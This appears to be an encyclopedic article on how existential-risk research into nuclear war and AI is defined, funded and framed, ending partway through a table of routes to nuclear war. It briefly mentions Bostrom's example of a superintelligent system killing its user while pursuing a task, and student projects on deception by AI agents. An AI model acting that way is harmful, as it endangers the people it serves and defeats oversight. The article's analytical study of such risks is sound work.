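# Research on existential risk from nuclear weapons and AI: how it is done and how it is judged

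## What existential-risk research is and where it came from

Existential-risk research studies events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Its main subjects include nuclear war, advanced artificial intelligence (AI), engineered pandemics, climate change and asteroid impacts. The field, which some authors call existential risk studies, draws on philosophy, physics, climate science, computer science and the study of disasters. It took shape as a single field in the early 2000s, although scientists had begun to warn of human extinction soon after the first atomic bombs. Researchers want to know how likely such events are, how they would unfold and what might prevent them. Their answers are unusually hard to check because humanity has never been through such an event.

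### What counts as existential

The term "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorted risks by scope and intensity. The scope of a risk is personal if it affects one person, local if it affects a region or group, and global if it affects everyone. Its intensity is endurable if the victims could recover and terminal if they could not. For example, a stolen car is a personal, endurable risk, while a genocide is a local, terminal one. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Bostrom defined them as risks that could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His Cold War example was an all-out war between the United States and the Soviet Union. He did not count a smaller nuclear exchange, such as one between India and Pakistan, because humankind as a whole would keep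 its potential.

The second half of that definition matters because it includes catastrophes that kill nobody. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) reworded it as the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Extinction is one of the four classes Bostrom listed. In permanent stagnation, people survive but never come near the highest level of technology open to them, perhaps because a stable world regime blocks further change. In flawed realisation, they reach that level, but in a form that is bad beyond repair. In subsequent ruination, they reach it in a good form and then lose it all. "Desirable" is a value judgement, and critics object, for instance in *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, that such a high threshold puts historical mass violence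 in a lesser category.

The philosopher Toby Ord gave the shortest definition in his book *The Precipice* (2020), where an existential risk is one that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". A passage in *Are existential risks just about humanity*, by the research group Convergence Analysis, makes clear that he did not mean that only humans count. The three definitions agree on the main point, which is that extinction counts and so does any permanent loss of comparable size.

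The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which Roger Pielke quotes in *Global Existential Risks*, defines "existential risk" more narrowly than Bostrom and Ord do, covering only human extinction. Their definitions also include a collapse that leaves a few million survivors with no hope of rebuilding.

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of death or serious harm on a worldwide scale, whether or not humanity recovers. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) gives wars and plagues as historical examples. Existential risks are the subset from which humanity could not recover, and Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, treat the possibility of recovery as the key difference. The threshold for a global catastrophe is a matter of convention. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*,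 a review of the field for the UN's disaster-risk office and the International Science Council, found thresholds of 10 million deaths, 10% of the world's population, and 25%, which today would be about two billion people. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed 100 million people on the highest estimate, or about 5.4% of the population, which is ten times the lowest threshold but below the other two. Their example of an event that did reach 10% is the Black Death, a global catastrophe from which humanity recovered.

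### Two kinds of probability

The word "probability" has two quite different meanings, so anyone who reads that an event has a 1-in-6 chance of happening this century needs to know which one applies.

A frequency-based probability is the number of times an event occurred in a long record, divided by the number of chances it had to occur. This method works tolerably well for asteroids. Bostrom cites an estimate that a body at least a kilometre across hits Earth about once every 500,000 years, or a chance of roughly 1 in 5,000 in any given century. Two people with the same record will get about the same number if they agree that the future will resemble the past.

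A subjective probability is a number expressing how strongly someone believes an event will happen, given their evidence. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk at the time because the people involved had to act on what they knew. To rule out probabilities based on whim, he later specified that the one that matters is what an ideally reasonable observer would assign on the available evidence. Bostrom wrote that if you cannot tell whether a cave holds a hungry lion, the cave is unsafe for you even if it is empty.

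Bayes' rule says how to update subjective probabilities. A person starts with the odds of one hypothesis over another and multiplies them by how much better the new evidence fits the first than the second. Odds that start at zero therefore stay at zero, whatever the evidence. Beard and Torres (2024) explain in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* that this is why no outcome should ever get a probability of zero, however outlandish it seems.

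The rules do not make people agree, though. *Existential Risks*, by Bostrom, cites two Cold War judgements. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of a nuclear war with the Soviet Union at "somewhere between one out of three and even". The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped to design early US nuclear strategy, reportedly thought it "absolutely certain" that the war would come and that everyone would die in it. The war did not happen, but this refutes neither man, because peace was at least as likely as war on Kennedy's figures and von Neumann set no date.

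### From the atomic scientists to the research centres

Scientists began to take human extinction seriously as a practical danger after the Second World War. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) starts with the researchers who stayed in Chicago after the first controlled nuclear chain reaction in 1942. These researchers helped to advance the Franck report of June 1945, a forecast of a dangerous and costly arms race and a plea against a surprise nuclear attack on Japan. They published the first issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* four months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Two years later its cover carried the Doomsday Clock, on which midnight stands for global destruction. The clock was a metaphor for the public rather than a measurement. The editor moved the hands from seven minutes to midnight to three in 1949, after the first Soviet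 nuclear test. They stood at two minutes in 1953, after the United States and the Soviet Union had both exploded hydrogen bombs.

By then people worried about fallout as well as the blast. Hermann Muller, the geneticist who had discovered that radiation can cause mutations, signed the Russell-Einstein Manifesto in 1955 with Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists. They wrote that nobody knew how widely lethal radioactive particles might spread, but that a war with hydrogen bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race". In 1957 Russell and Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had worked on the wartime bomb programme, started the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs. Pugwash kept communication open through some of the tensest years of the Cold War, and its participants did background work for the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968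 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Rotblat and the conferences won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

In the early 1980s the suspected route to extinction changed again, to nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks the sun and temperatures and harvests fall. The idea had some support from geology, where Luis and Walter Alvarez had proposed in 1980 that dust from an asteroid impact killed the dinosaurs in much the same way. After the rediscovery of the Chicxulub crater in Mexico in 1990, most scientists accepted that global catastrophes do happen.

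All these people worried about particular dangers, usually the one closest to their own science. Beard and Torres date the field from Bostrom's 2002 paper, because he grouped nuclear war, badly programmed machines, engineered viruses and asteroids together based on what they might do to humanity's future. A year later the astronomer Martin Rees published *Our Final Century*, in which he gave civilisation about a 50% chance of surviving the next hundred years. Beard and Torres, who work in the field themselves, think this estimate has little scientific value but grant that it drew attention to the subject. Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, Seth Baum founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2011, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk opened at Cambridge in 2012.

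### Three approaches

Beard and Torres divide the field's history up to 2020 into three waves. They add that the waves are not schools of thought, because the same people moved between them and older approaches continued alongside newer ones.

The transhumanist approach began with Bostrom. Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits, and Bostrom combined this with a form of utilitarianism in which a larger number of good lives makes a better world. On this view, if the future could hold vast numbers of enhanced people, anything that prevents those lives is a loss on that scale. The approach mostly used the atomic scientists' method of taking one hazard at a time and tracing the path from trigger to disaster. It also used the doomsday argument, which needs almost no evidence about any hazard. In this argument, a person reasons as if drawn at random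 from all the humans who will ever live. Suppose 100 billion have been born so far. If the final total is 200 billion, the chance of being among the first 100 billion is 1 in 2; if the total is 100 trillion, it is 1 in 1,000. By Bayes' rule, being among the first 100 billion therefore raises the odds of the smaller total, and so of an earlier end to humanity, by a factor of 500. According to Beard and Torres, such arguments were widely accepted inside the field but generally met with scepticism outside it.

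The longtermist approach grew up with effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Many of them reasoned that improving the far future should take priority because most people who will ever live are still to come. They relied heavily on expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. In a well-known example, Bostrom calculated that if Earth could still support 10¹⁶ human lives (ten million billion), then cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives, or a hundred million. Such a change in probability is far too small to measure. Because these calculations depended so heavily on probabilities, researchers wanted numbers, and they turned to surveys of experts, simple models and the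 best guesses of individual authors. Many longtermists also made AI their priority. Beard and Torres attribute this largely to how few people were working on it and how much longtermists thought extra effort could achieve, and not necessarily to a belief that AI was the most likely cause of disaster.

Researchers from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy introduced the most recent approach. They doubt that a catastrophe has a single cause. Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Cedervall Lauta and Matthijs Maas, who study disaster law and policy, separate the hazard from people's vulnerability to it and from the exposure that connects the two. With a supervolcano, the eruption is the hazard, the failure of harvests is the vulnerability, and the worldwide loss of sunlight is the exposure. On this view, even a modest shock could bring down an already fragile society. Researchers who take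 this approach tend to say less about the far future and more about present dangers, and some prefer the term "global catastrophic risk".

The three approaches would lead researchers to study the same nuclear war differently. A transhumanist would ask whether civilisation could ever return to its earlier course of development. A longtermist would ask how much a given sum of money would reduce the risk, and a disaster researcher would ask which food systems would fail and who would be affected.

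### No precedent and no witness

Societies learned to cope with earthquakes, epidemics and industrial accidents by adjusting after they happened. For existential risks, Bostrom wrote, "there is no opportunity to learn from errors". Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh similarly argue that global catastrophes in general are very rare or have never happened, so there is little data on them.

Humanity's survival so far is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because nobody would be left to observe an extinction. Anyone looking back will find that humanity survived, whether the danger was slight or enormous. A long record of survival still provides some evidence. Humanity has lived with asteroids and volcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, and Bostrom takes this, together with scientific models of the hazards, as good reason to think they are unlikely to end the species within a century.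 Nuclear weapons have existed only since 1945, and powerful AI for a much shorter time, so their records provide less reassurance.

Asking what odds a person would accept on a bet can discipline a subjective probability, but this doesn't work for human extinction. As Bostrom remarked in a footnote, betting on it would be foolish because nobody could collect. Researchers can count lesser events that might lead to the catastrophe, such as crises, accidents and failed tests. They need judgement to get from those counts to the probability of the catastrophe itself, so any estimate of the whole risk includes a subjective probability.

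### Why nuclear war and AI

Nuclear war and AI are both human-made dangers, and neither has the long survival record that lets researchers estimate the risk from asteroids. Different evidence is missing for each, which makes the two useful to compare.

Nobody disputes that nuclear weapons can cause mass destruction. Two bombs destroyed two cities in 1945, and governments have since come close to using others. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the commander of a Soviet submarine believed he was under attack and wanted to respond with nuclear weapons, but another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, overruled him. According to Beard and Bronson, the incident stayed largely unknown until 2002, so even a long record of crises can omit serious incidents. The consequences of a nuclear war remain uncertain. Bostrom thought in 2002 that its effects on the climate were poorly understood. By 2013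 he was writing that one might expect people to rebuild civilisation eventually, even after a global thermonuclear war, and that anyone who predicts a permanent collapse should explain why people would fail to rebuild.

Researchers dispute how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Nuclear weapons are designed to do harm, but in Bostrom's early example the harm from AI is a by-product. People give a superintelligent system a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. No system has done anything like this, and researchers disagree about whether one ever would.

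Researchers can experiment on existing AI systems, whereas nobody can rerun the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 with a different officer on the submarine. An evaluator can give an AI system the same task a thousand times, change one sentence of the instructions, run it a thousand times more and compare how often the system behaves in a given way. These results are observed frequencies, but they describe only the system tested, and the argument about extinction usually concerns a later and much more capable one.

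## Who does the research, who pays for it and where it appears

Many people who study nuclear war or AI safety would not call their work existential-risk research. A physicist who models fallout and an engineer who tests chatbots have different employers, conferences and vocabularies, and neither needs the term. Far fewer people study existential risk as a stated aim, and some of them have tried to count how many do.

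### What a search for the field finds

For *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (2025), Jehn, Engler and colleagues searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly publications, for every document containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk". The search, on 3 July 2024, returned 3,437 documents. Sorting them was the hard part, because many were irrelevant, such as those about the existential risk to a patient or an industry.

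The researchers sorted the documents by bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar if they cite the same references. A shared reference counts for less if many other documents cite it too. If only two papers in the set cite a report, it adds 1/2 to the strength of the link between them, while a reference cited by a hundred documents adds only 1/100. Software then grouped the documents with the strongest links. Roughly half of the documents had no real connection to the main group and dropped out, though the researchers checked these by hand for anything important. They also read titles and abstracts in each cluster and discarded eight clusters that most of the researchers judged off topic and three small ones with very few relevant documents. This left ten clusters and 1,105 documents.

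The AI cluster has the most papers, followed closely by climate change. A "foundations" cluster contains the definitions and general arguments, including Bostrom's papers. The other seven cover governance, pandemics, transhumanism, food security and global resilience, risk management, reasoning about risk, and emerging biotechnologies. The clusters are based on who cites whom, which is only a rough guide to subject matter. For example, Ord's *The Precipice*, a general book about existential risk, is in the food security cluster.

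The literature grew from about 10 documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Some of those mention the subject only in passing, but a separate bibliography that researchers tagged by hand shows the same trend. In 2020, output fell in most clusters but rose in the one on pandemics, probably because researchers switched to COVID-19. The field is still small enough that one person could keep up with it by reading about three documents a week.

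The research also comes from a narrow group of people. Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom contribute around 60% of the publications, and nearly all the rest come from other rich countries. About 75% of authors are men, according to software that guesses gender from first names, and none of the ten most prolific is a woman. Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, and David Denkenberger, of the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies how to produce food after a catastrophe, have published the most. A small group writes most of the papers, especially in the food security cluster, where ten papers that agree may come from only a few separate teams.

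The field has no journal of its own. *Futures* and *AI & Society* are prominent in the overall count, but Jehn and colleagues found that *Futures* features only in the foundations cluster and *AI & Society* only in the clusters on AI and on reasoning about risk. They recommend new conferences and perhaps a new journal, but concede that the field may be too small for one and might do better publishing in other fields' journals. For now, papers on nuclear winter and papers on AI go to different editors and referees, and readers have to look for them in different places.

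### Why nuclear war has no cluster

Around a quarter of each year's publications focus on AI. Publications on nuclear war do not form a cluster, although nuclear war was what first made scientists worry about extinction in an organised way.

The search method mostly explains this. Research on nuclear war was more than half a century old when Bostrom coined "existential risk" in 2002, and it already had its own standard works. Researchers in the field did not need the new phrase, so a search for it misses their work. Jehn and colleagues give two examples of missing work: a 2019 simulation by Coupe and colleagues of the climate after a nuclear war, and a 2022 study by Xia and colleagues of how that climate would affect food supplies. Even one of Jehn's own papers, on seaweed as a food source after a nuclear war, is missing because it uses neither search term.

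A few nuclear papers were included. In one, James Scouras argued in 2019 that nuclear war clearly qualifies as a global catastrophic risk, while admitting that estimates of its consequences are very uncertain. In another, Pearce and Denkenberger calculated in 2018 that no country needs more than 100 nuclear weapons for deterrence. But these papers are too few, and share too few references, to form a group.

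AI risk had the opposite history. Bostrom's 2002 paper mentions AI only in passing, but many of the field's early researchers were particularly interested in it and cited each other. A method that groups documents by shared references easily identifies that kind of literature.

The AI cluster is still an undercount. Much of the technical research appears on websites such as the AI Alignment Forum, which scholarly catalogues do not cover. In a 2022 study cited by the review, Kirchner and colleagues gathered AI safety research from many sources and found that only a small fraction was published through academic channels. The search also stopped in July 2024, so it misses more than two years of rapid growth in AI research.

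These counts therefore show what people who use the field's vocabulary write about, but not whether the world as a whole pays more attention to AI than to nuclear war. By contrast, when Boyd and Wilson searched the United Nations' digital library for existential hazards in 2020, 69% of the mentions concerned nuclear war.

### The centres that study both risks

Only a few centres study several existential risks together, according to Physics Today's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (2026). More centres specialise in one risk, such as climate change or nuclear war.

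The best-established research group in the field is the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which Martin Rees founded with the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In 2025 it launched a one-year master's degree in global risk and resilience. The first class had about 30 students from 14 countries, with backgrounds ranging from mathematics to medicine, and the first PhD students will start in autumn 2027. Some of the centre's researchers have worked inside government agencies. Others have run role-playing exercises with military leaders to show them how easily their decisions can make a conflict more likely. The director, S. M. Amadae, told Physics Today that the leaders had needed surprisingly little persuasion to add new kinds of weapons to their arsenals.

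The astrophysicist Daniel Holz created the Existential Risk Laboratory, or XLab, at the University of Chicago. It teaches an undergraduate class called "Are we doomed?" and runs a ten-week summer fellowship, which more than 100 students have attended since 2022. Their projects have included the climate effects of nuclear winter and deception by AI agents. XLab does not offer a degree yet, though Holz hopes to create a new discipline eventually. The public-health physician Stephen Luby co-founded the Existential Risks Initiative at Stanford and is helping to design a reactor that turns waste methane into protein for fish farms, which could be useful in a food shortage from any cause.

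Outside the universities, Baum's Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, studies the whole range of hazards. RAND, a research organisation that has long worked for the US military, entered the field because Congress ordered a risk assessment in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. RAND's assessment, published in 2024, covers nuclear war, AI, pandemics, climate change, supervolcanoes and impacts from space.

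The Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark started, funds research and also takes part in it. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) spent 18 months working with the institute on how AI affects nuclear, biological, cyber and military risks. They held roundtables with specialists in each area, then wrote a joint report on how AI changes threats, vulnerabilities and consequences. Their main conclusion was that AI alters the speed and scale of existing dangers. Holz takes a similar view. He told Physics Today that the worry is generally "AI plus something else", such as AI and nuclear command. Bostrom's work on superintelligence covers a different subject, in which the AI system itself causes the catastrophe. Two studies of "AI risk" may therefore have very little in common, depending on which of these subjects each one covers.

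The University of Oxford closed Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, the centre that did most to create the field, on 16 April 2024, after what the institute described as growing administrative difficulties with the Faculty of Philosophy. Jehn and colleagues still list it among the four institutions where many of the most prolific authors worked.

### The Doomsday Clock

Holz also chairs the board that sets the Doomsday Clock, the best-known product of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The Bulletin is now mainly a media organisation, with a magazine and a free website covering nuclear risk, climate change and what it calls disruptive technologies. On 27 January 2026 it moved the clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. The accompanying statement, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026), cites three regional conflicts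 involving nuclear powers, the approaching end of the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons, and the spread of AI through the armed forces of the United States, Russia and China. It also cites climate change and new biological dangers. The clock still stood at 85 seconds in September, according to *The Bulletin warns of global risks after Miwon Peace Prize win* (The Korea Times, 2026).

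The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists sets the Doomsday Clock by judgement, without a formula. Its editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, moved the hands as he saw fit until he died in 1973, and the organisation's board then took over. As the Bulletin's *Science and Security Board* explains, a vote in 2008 split the board in two, and the experts on the Science and Security Board now decide. According to UChicago News' *The Doomsday Clock, explained*, eighteen specialists, in fields from diplomacy to nuclear science, meet twice a year to discuss events and trends. They consult colleagues and a separate board of sponsors that includes Nobel laureates, and they announce the result in late January. Rachel Bronson, who then ran the Bulletin, said in The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock* that the Clock's time is a judgement about whether humanity is safer or at greater risk than in previous years.

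The Doomsday Clock does not measure anything the way a thermometer does. The artist Martyl Langsdorf set its hands at seven minutes to midnight in 1947 partly because it looked good to her. Nobody has defined what a second stands for, so there is no way to turn 85 seconds into a probability, or to say how much more dangerous the world became when the clock moved by four seconds. An older Scientific American column, *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again*, complained of "faux precision", which seems right. In 404 Media's *The Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight. Does Anyone Care?* (2026), Joseph Cirincione, a veteran of nuclear policy who thinks the clock is worth keeping, asked what a move from 89 seconds to 75 would mean.

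The setting shows, at most, that the board thinks things are worse this year than last. Comparisons over decades are less reliable because the list of dangers has changed. The 1953 setting of two minutes to midnight referred to nuclear weapons alone, but the Bulletin has counted climate change since 2007 and now considers AI and biology as well. The 2026 setting is therefore not evidence that nuclear war is more likely than it was in 1953. Mediaite's *Stop Taking the 'Doomsday Clock' Seriously* adds that the clock stood at seven minutes throughout the Cuban missile crisis and at twelve a year later. This is a good objection to using the clock to measure danger on a given day, but a weaker objection to using it to judge longer trends, since the crisis was over in two weeks and the test ban treaty followed in 1963.

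The Bulletin's current head, Alexandra Bell, does not claim that the clock predicts anything. She told 404 Media that people respond to the symbol and doubted that a written statement alone would reach as many of them. That is a reasonable defence of the clock as publicity. Researchers can fairly cite the clock's setting as the opinion of 18 well-informed people, though citing those people's reasons would be better. They should not use the setting as data in a model.

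### Where the rest of the work happens

Governments own nuclear weapons and employ many of the people who know most about them. In the United States these people work at the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia and in the armed forces, and much of what they know is secret. Outside government, researchers at arms-control institutes study treaties, arsenals and the policies of nuclear states. They tend to regard the harm from any nuclear explosion as reason enough for their work. They seldom compare nuclear war with other dangers or ask whether civilisation would recover from it, which determines whether it is an existential risk.

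In AI, private companies build the systems and do much of the research on their dangers, including tests before release. Governments became involved later. The UK AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models, also runs the Alignment Project, which pays for outside research on making AI systems do what people intend. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a survey of grant-makers updated on 1 November, the project has more than £27 million from backers that include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and charities. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run a programme called AI Forge with the government's AI standards centre. Its current awards give university teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work on understanding and controlling AI systems. Independent evaluators and research groups, such as Apollo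 Research and FAR.AI, also work on AI safety but don't sell a leading model of their own.

Outsiders can do more in AI research than in nuclear research. A student with a modest budget can run experiments on a public AI model, or download one and study how it works internally, but can't inspect nuclear war plans. AI companies still decide who has access to their unreleased systems, which are usually the most capable.

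### Who pays

The MacArthur Foundation, a large US charity, was for many years the most important private funder of nuclear work. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* puts its support for nuclear security at $460 million over three decades. Its last big programme spent $100 million between 2015 and 2020 to help eliminate the world's stocks of material that could go into weapons. In 2020 an outside evaluation found that the recipients had done a lot of good, for example by keeping channels of communication open between governments, but that the programme had no clear path to its targets, which included a negotiated agreement on the material by 2030. The foundation made $30 million in final grants from 2021 to 2023 and then left the field.

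MacArthur left the field because the very ambitious goal it had chosen looked out of reach, not because the danger had passed. The feeling in the field is clear from the title of the Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*. The association was one of the 87 organisations that had received money from the programme. MacArthur estimated that its grants had made up about 45% of philanthropic funding for civil-society groups working on nuclear issues.

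Toma (2022) expected MacArthur's departure to leave a gap of about $5 million a year, after allowing for new funders. MacArthur had been spending much more than that, roughly $17 million a year during its big programme and $10 million a year at the end, so the gap could be much larger if the new funders leave. Toma also argued that filling the gap would not be enough, because the field was already badly short of money. A forecasting question, *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, cites yearly totals from a database of peace and security grants: $83.7 million in 2018, $49.8 million in 2019 and $27.2 million in 2021. Funding probably did fall, but the size of the fall is doubtful because grants are often added to databases late and a few large grants can distort a single year's total.

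Some nuclear funders remain. Ploughshares, which was founded in San Francisco in 1981 and supports only nuclear work, asked for year-end donations in *Forty-five years of building a safer world* (2026). Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, has a fund for nuclear weapons policy, though its AI work is larger.

AI safety has far more private money, and the amount is growing fast. The table gives Manifund's figures for six of the larger funders.

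| Funder | Source of the money | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | Mainly Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | A large stake in OpenAI | none | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | Donors it advises | $60 million | $200 million |
| Astralis Foundation | A pool of more than a dozen donors | not given | $100 million |
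| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, joined in 2026 by Moskovitz | $35 million | $64 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million | $20 million |

The amounts for all funders on Manifund's list total about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Both totals are rough. Some money is counted twice because one funder gives it to another that passes it on, and several of the 2026 figures are plans. Longview's $200 million was a goal in a job advertisement that it has since taken down, and the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI grants by November. Coefficient's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general, so part of it may go to risks other than AI. Manifund makes AI safety grants too and is on its own list.

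These problems are small compared with the funding gap between the two fields. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), FAR.AI alone obtained commitments in 2025 worth as much as MacArthur's final three years of grants to the whole nuclear field. In July 2026 Coefficient announced a single grant of $160 million, more than MacArthur's last big nuclear programme spent in six years. This comparison covers only philanthropy, though. Governments also pay for the weapons laboratories, and AI companies pay for their own safety teams.

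Independent researchers live largely on grants, most of which come from a few donors. Coefficient accounts for more than half of the expected total for 2026. Moskovitz, its main donor along with Tuna, is also paying for nearly half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round. Tallinn, who is paying for the rest, co-founded the Cambridge centre. Coefficient, under its old name, also funded the review by Jehn and colleagues. The people who do the research, pay for it and survey it therefore overlap, though this doesn't show that the results are biased.

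Institutions with a history of nuclear work are moving into AI, where funding is available. In July the Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced $100 million over five years for security work on AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. It had already made $10 million in exploratory grants, and the recipients named in its April statement (Hewlett Foundation, 2026) include RAND and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, both of which have long records in nuclear policy. MacArthur now has a major programme called AI Opportunity, according to the programme list published with the MacArthur Foundation's *Increasing Our Charitable Giving Through 2028* (2026).

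## Stating the question: which outcome, by what route, by when

"How dangerous is nuclear war?" and "How dangerous is AI?" are too vague to study, partly because people use the word "risk" for different things: a hazard, the chance that something will happen, the damage if it does, or the chance and the damage together. Two researchers can therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about "the risk".

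The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), which Congress ordered, breaks risk into four questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, what the consequences would be, and over what period it might happen. The first three come from a 1981 paper by the risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick, and the fourth from later work by Paté-Cornell. The committee did not estimate any risks. Its questions apply equally well to AI, although people disagree much more about what can go wrong with AI.

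### How bad is bad enough

An estimate of the probability of catastrophe means nothing until the analyst has fixed how severe an event must be to count. Seth Baum made this point in 2020, in a reply to SJ Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox, who had reviewed ten methods of estimating the probability of existential catastrophe. In a summary for GCRI, his institute, Baum noted that Beard, Rowe and Fox set the minimum at the collapse of civilisation, while other researchers set it at human extinction. Wherever the minimum lies, the estimate has two parts:

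probability of catastrophe = probability of the event × probability that the event, if it happens, is at least that severe

Whether a nuclear war starts depends on crises, accidents and the people who command the weapons. Whether it then becomes an existential catastrophe depends on food, disease and how well the survivors cope. Different experts study the two questions.

Suppose India and Pakistan fight a nuclear war that kills 50 million people. That is a global catastrophe by one threshold listed in *Extinction of the human species*, 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, but not by the Global Challenges Foundation's threshold of 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people. The war might cross the second threshold if smoke from the burning cities ruined harvests elsewhere. The National Academies report that attacks on tens to hundreds of cities could put hundreds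 of millions of people at risk of starvation.

The choice greatly affects the estimate. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 2% chance that such a war will start in the next ten years. The figures in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Threshold | Chance that the war, if it happens, reaches it | Chance of a war this severe starting within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million deaths | 60% | 1.2%, or 1 in 83 |
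| 10% of humanity | 5% | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| Half of humanity | 0.2% | 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000 |
| Extinction | 0.01% | 0.0002%, or 1 in 500,000 |

The analyst has the same beliefs about the war in every row, but the answer to "how likely is a catastrophe?" varies by a factor of 6,000.

The collapse of civilisation has no row because nobody knows how many deaths would cause it. An analyst who includes it must also estimate that threshold. If the threshold is equally likely to be the loss of 10% of humanity or of half, the chance that the war causes collapse is half of 5% plus half of 0.2%, or 2.6%. Nearly all of that comes from the lower threshold, so the result depends mostly on a guess about how fragile civilisation is.

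One solution is to publish the whole table. The National Academies describe this as giving the probability of exceeding each level of harm within a set time. Readers can then apply whichever threshold they care about.

Some thresholds also involve a value judgement. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) warn in *Existential Risk Assessment*, their reply to Baum, that "existential catastrophe" can be either a descriptive or a normative term. An observer could count deaths, but would need a view of what a good future is to decide whether humanity had lost its potential. Extinction avoids that difficulty, but the philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, rejects plain extinction as a definition, partly because humanity is bound to die out eventually. Whether extinction is a catastrophe depends on when it happens, so even this threshold needs a date.

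Inconsistent severity thresholds are a common fault. Beard, Rowe and Fox's *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* reviews studies of extinction, collapse and global catastrophe, along with some that don't specify a severity. Comparing their numbers means comparing the probabilities of different outcomes. The threshold can also shift within one argument, as when an author explains why extinction matters and then quotes the probability of a war that kills 10 million people. With the invented figures above, this would overstate the probability of extinction by a factor of 6,000.

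### Over what period

A probability without a time limit is just as hard to interpret. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk*, pointed out that even a very low annual chance of nuclear war, if it never fell, would make catastrophe nearly certain over enough years. If the chance is p every year, regardless of what happened in earlier years, the chance of at least one war in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. An annual chance of 0.2% gives about 2% over ten years, 18% over a century and 86% over a thousand years. One author's "2% risk" and another's "18% risk" may therefore reflect the same annual chance over different periods.

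The formula assumes that the danger stays constant, which is doubtful over a century, because arsenals, governments and technology will all change. The National Academies looked about ten years ahead. An analyst estimating deaths from nuclear war should state both the date by which the war must start and how long afterwards a death still counts, because famine could go on killing people for years after the last explosion.

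A constant annual chance makes even less sense for AI, since the danger depends on what the systems can do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), defines its scope mainly by capability. It covers systems that match or exceed 99% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves new risks from superintelligence for later. Shah and colleagues thought it plausible that powerful systems would arrive by 2030 but were very unsure. Defining the scope by capability works well for planning safety measures, but to estimate the probability of an outcome by a given date, a researcher must also estimate when the capability will arrive.

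### Routes to nuclear war and routes to AI catastrophe

After settling on the outcome and the period, the analyst lists the ways the outcome could happen. The National Academies group the routes to nuclear war into seven classes.

| Class | How the war starts |
|---|---|
| Preventive | A state attacks a country that has no nuclear weapons, or is just acquiring them, to stop it from starting a nuclear war later |
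| Preemptive | A state strikes first because it expects the other side to do so, or sees a big advantage in going first |
| Escalatory | One side in a conventional war turns to nuclear weapons |
| Catalytic | A state uses nuclear weapons because non-nuclear weapons threaten its existence, or that of an ally it has firmly promised to defend |
| Accidental | An unintended mishap leads to war |
| Unauthorised | A subordinate decides to use nuclear weapons without direction from the leadership |
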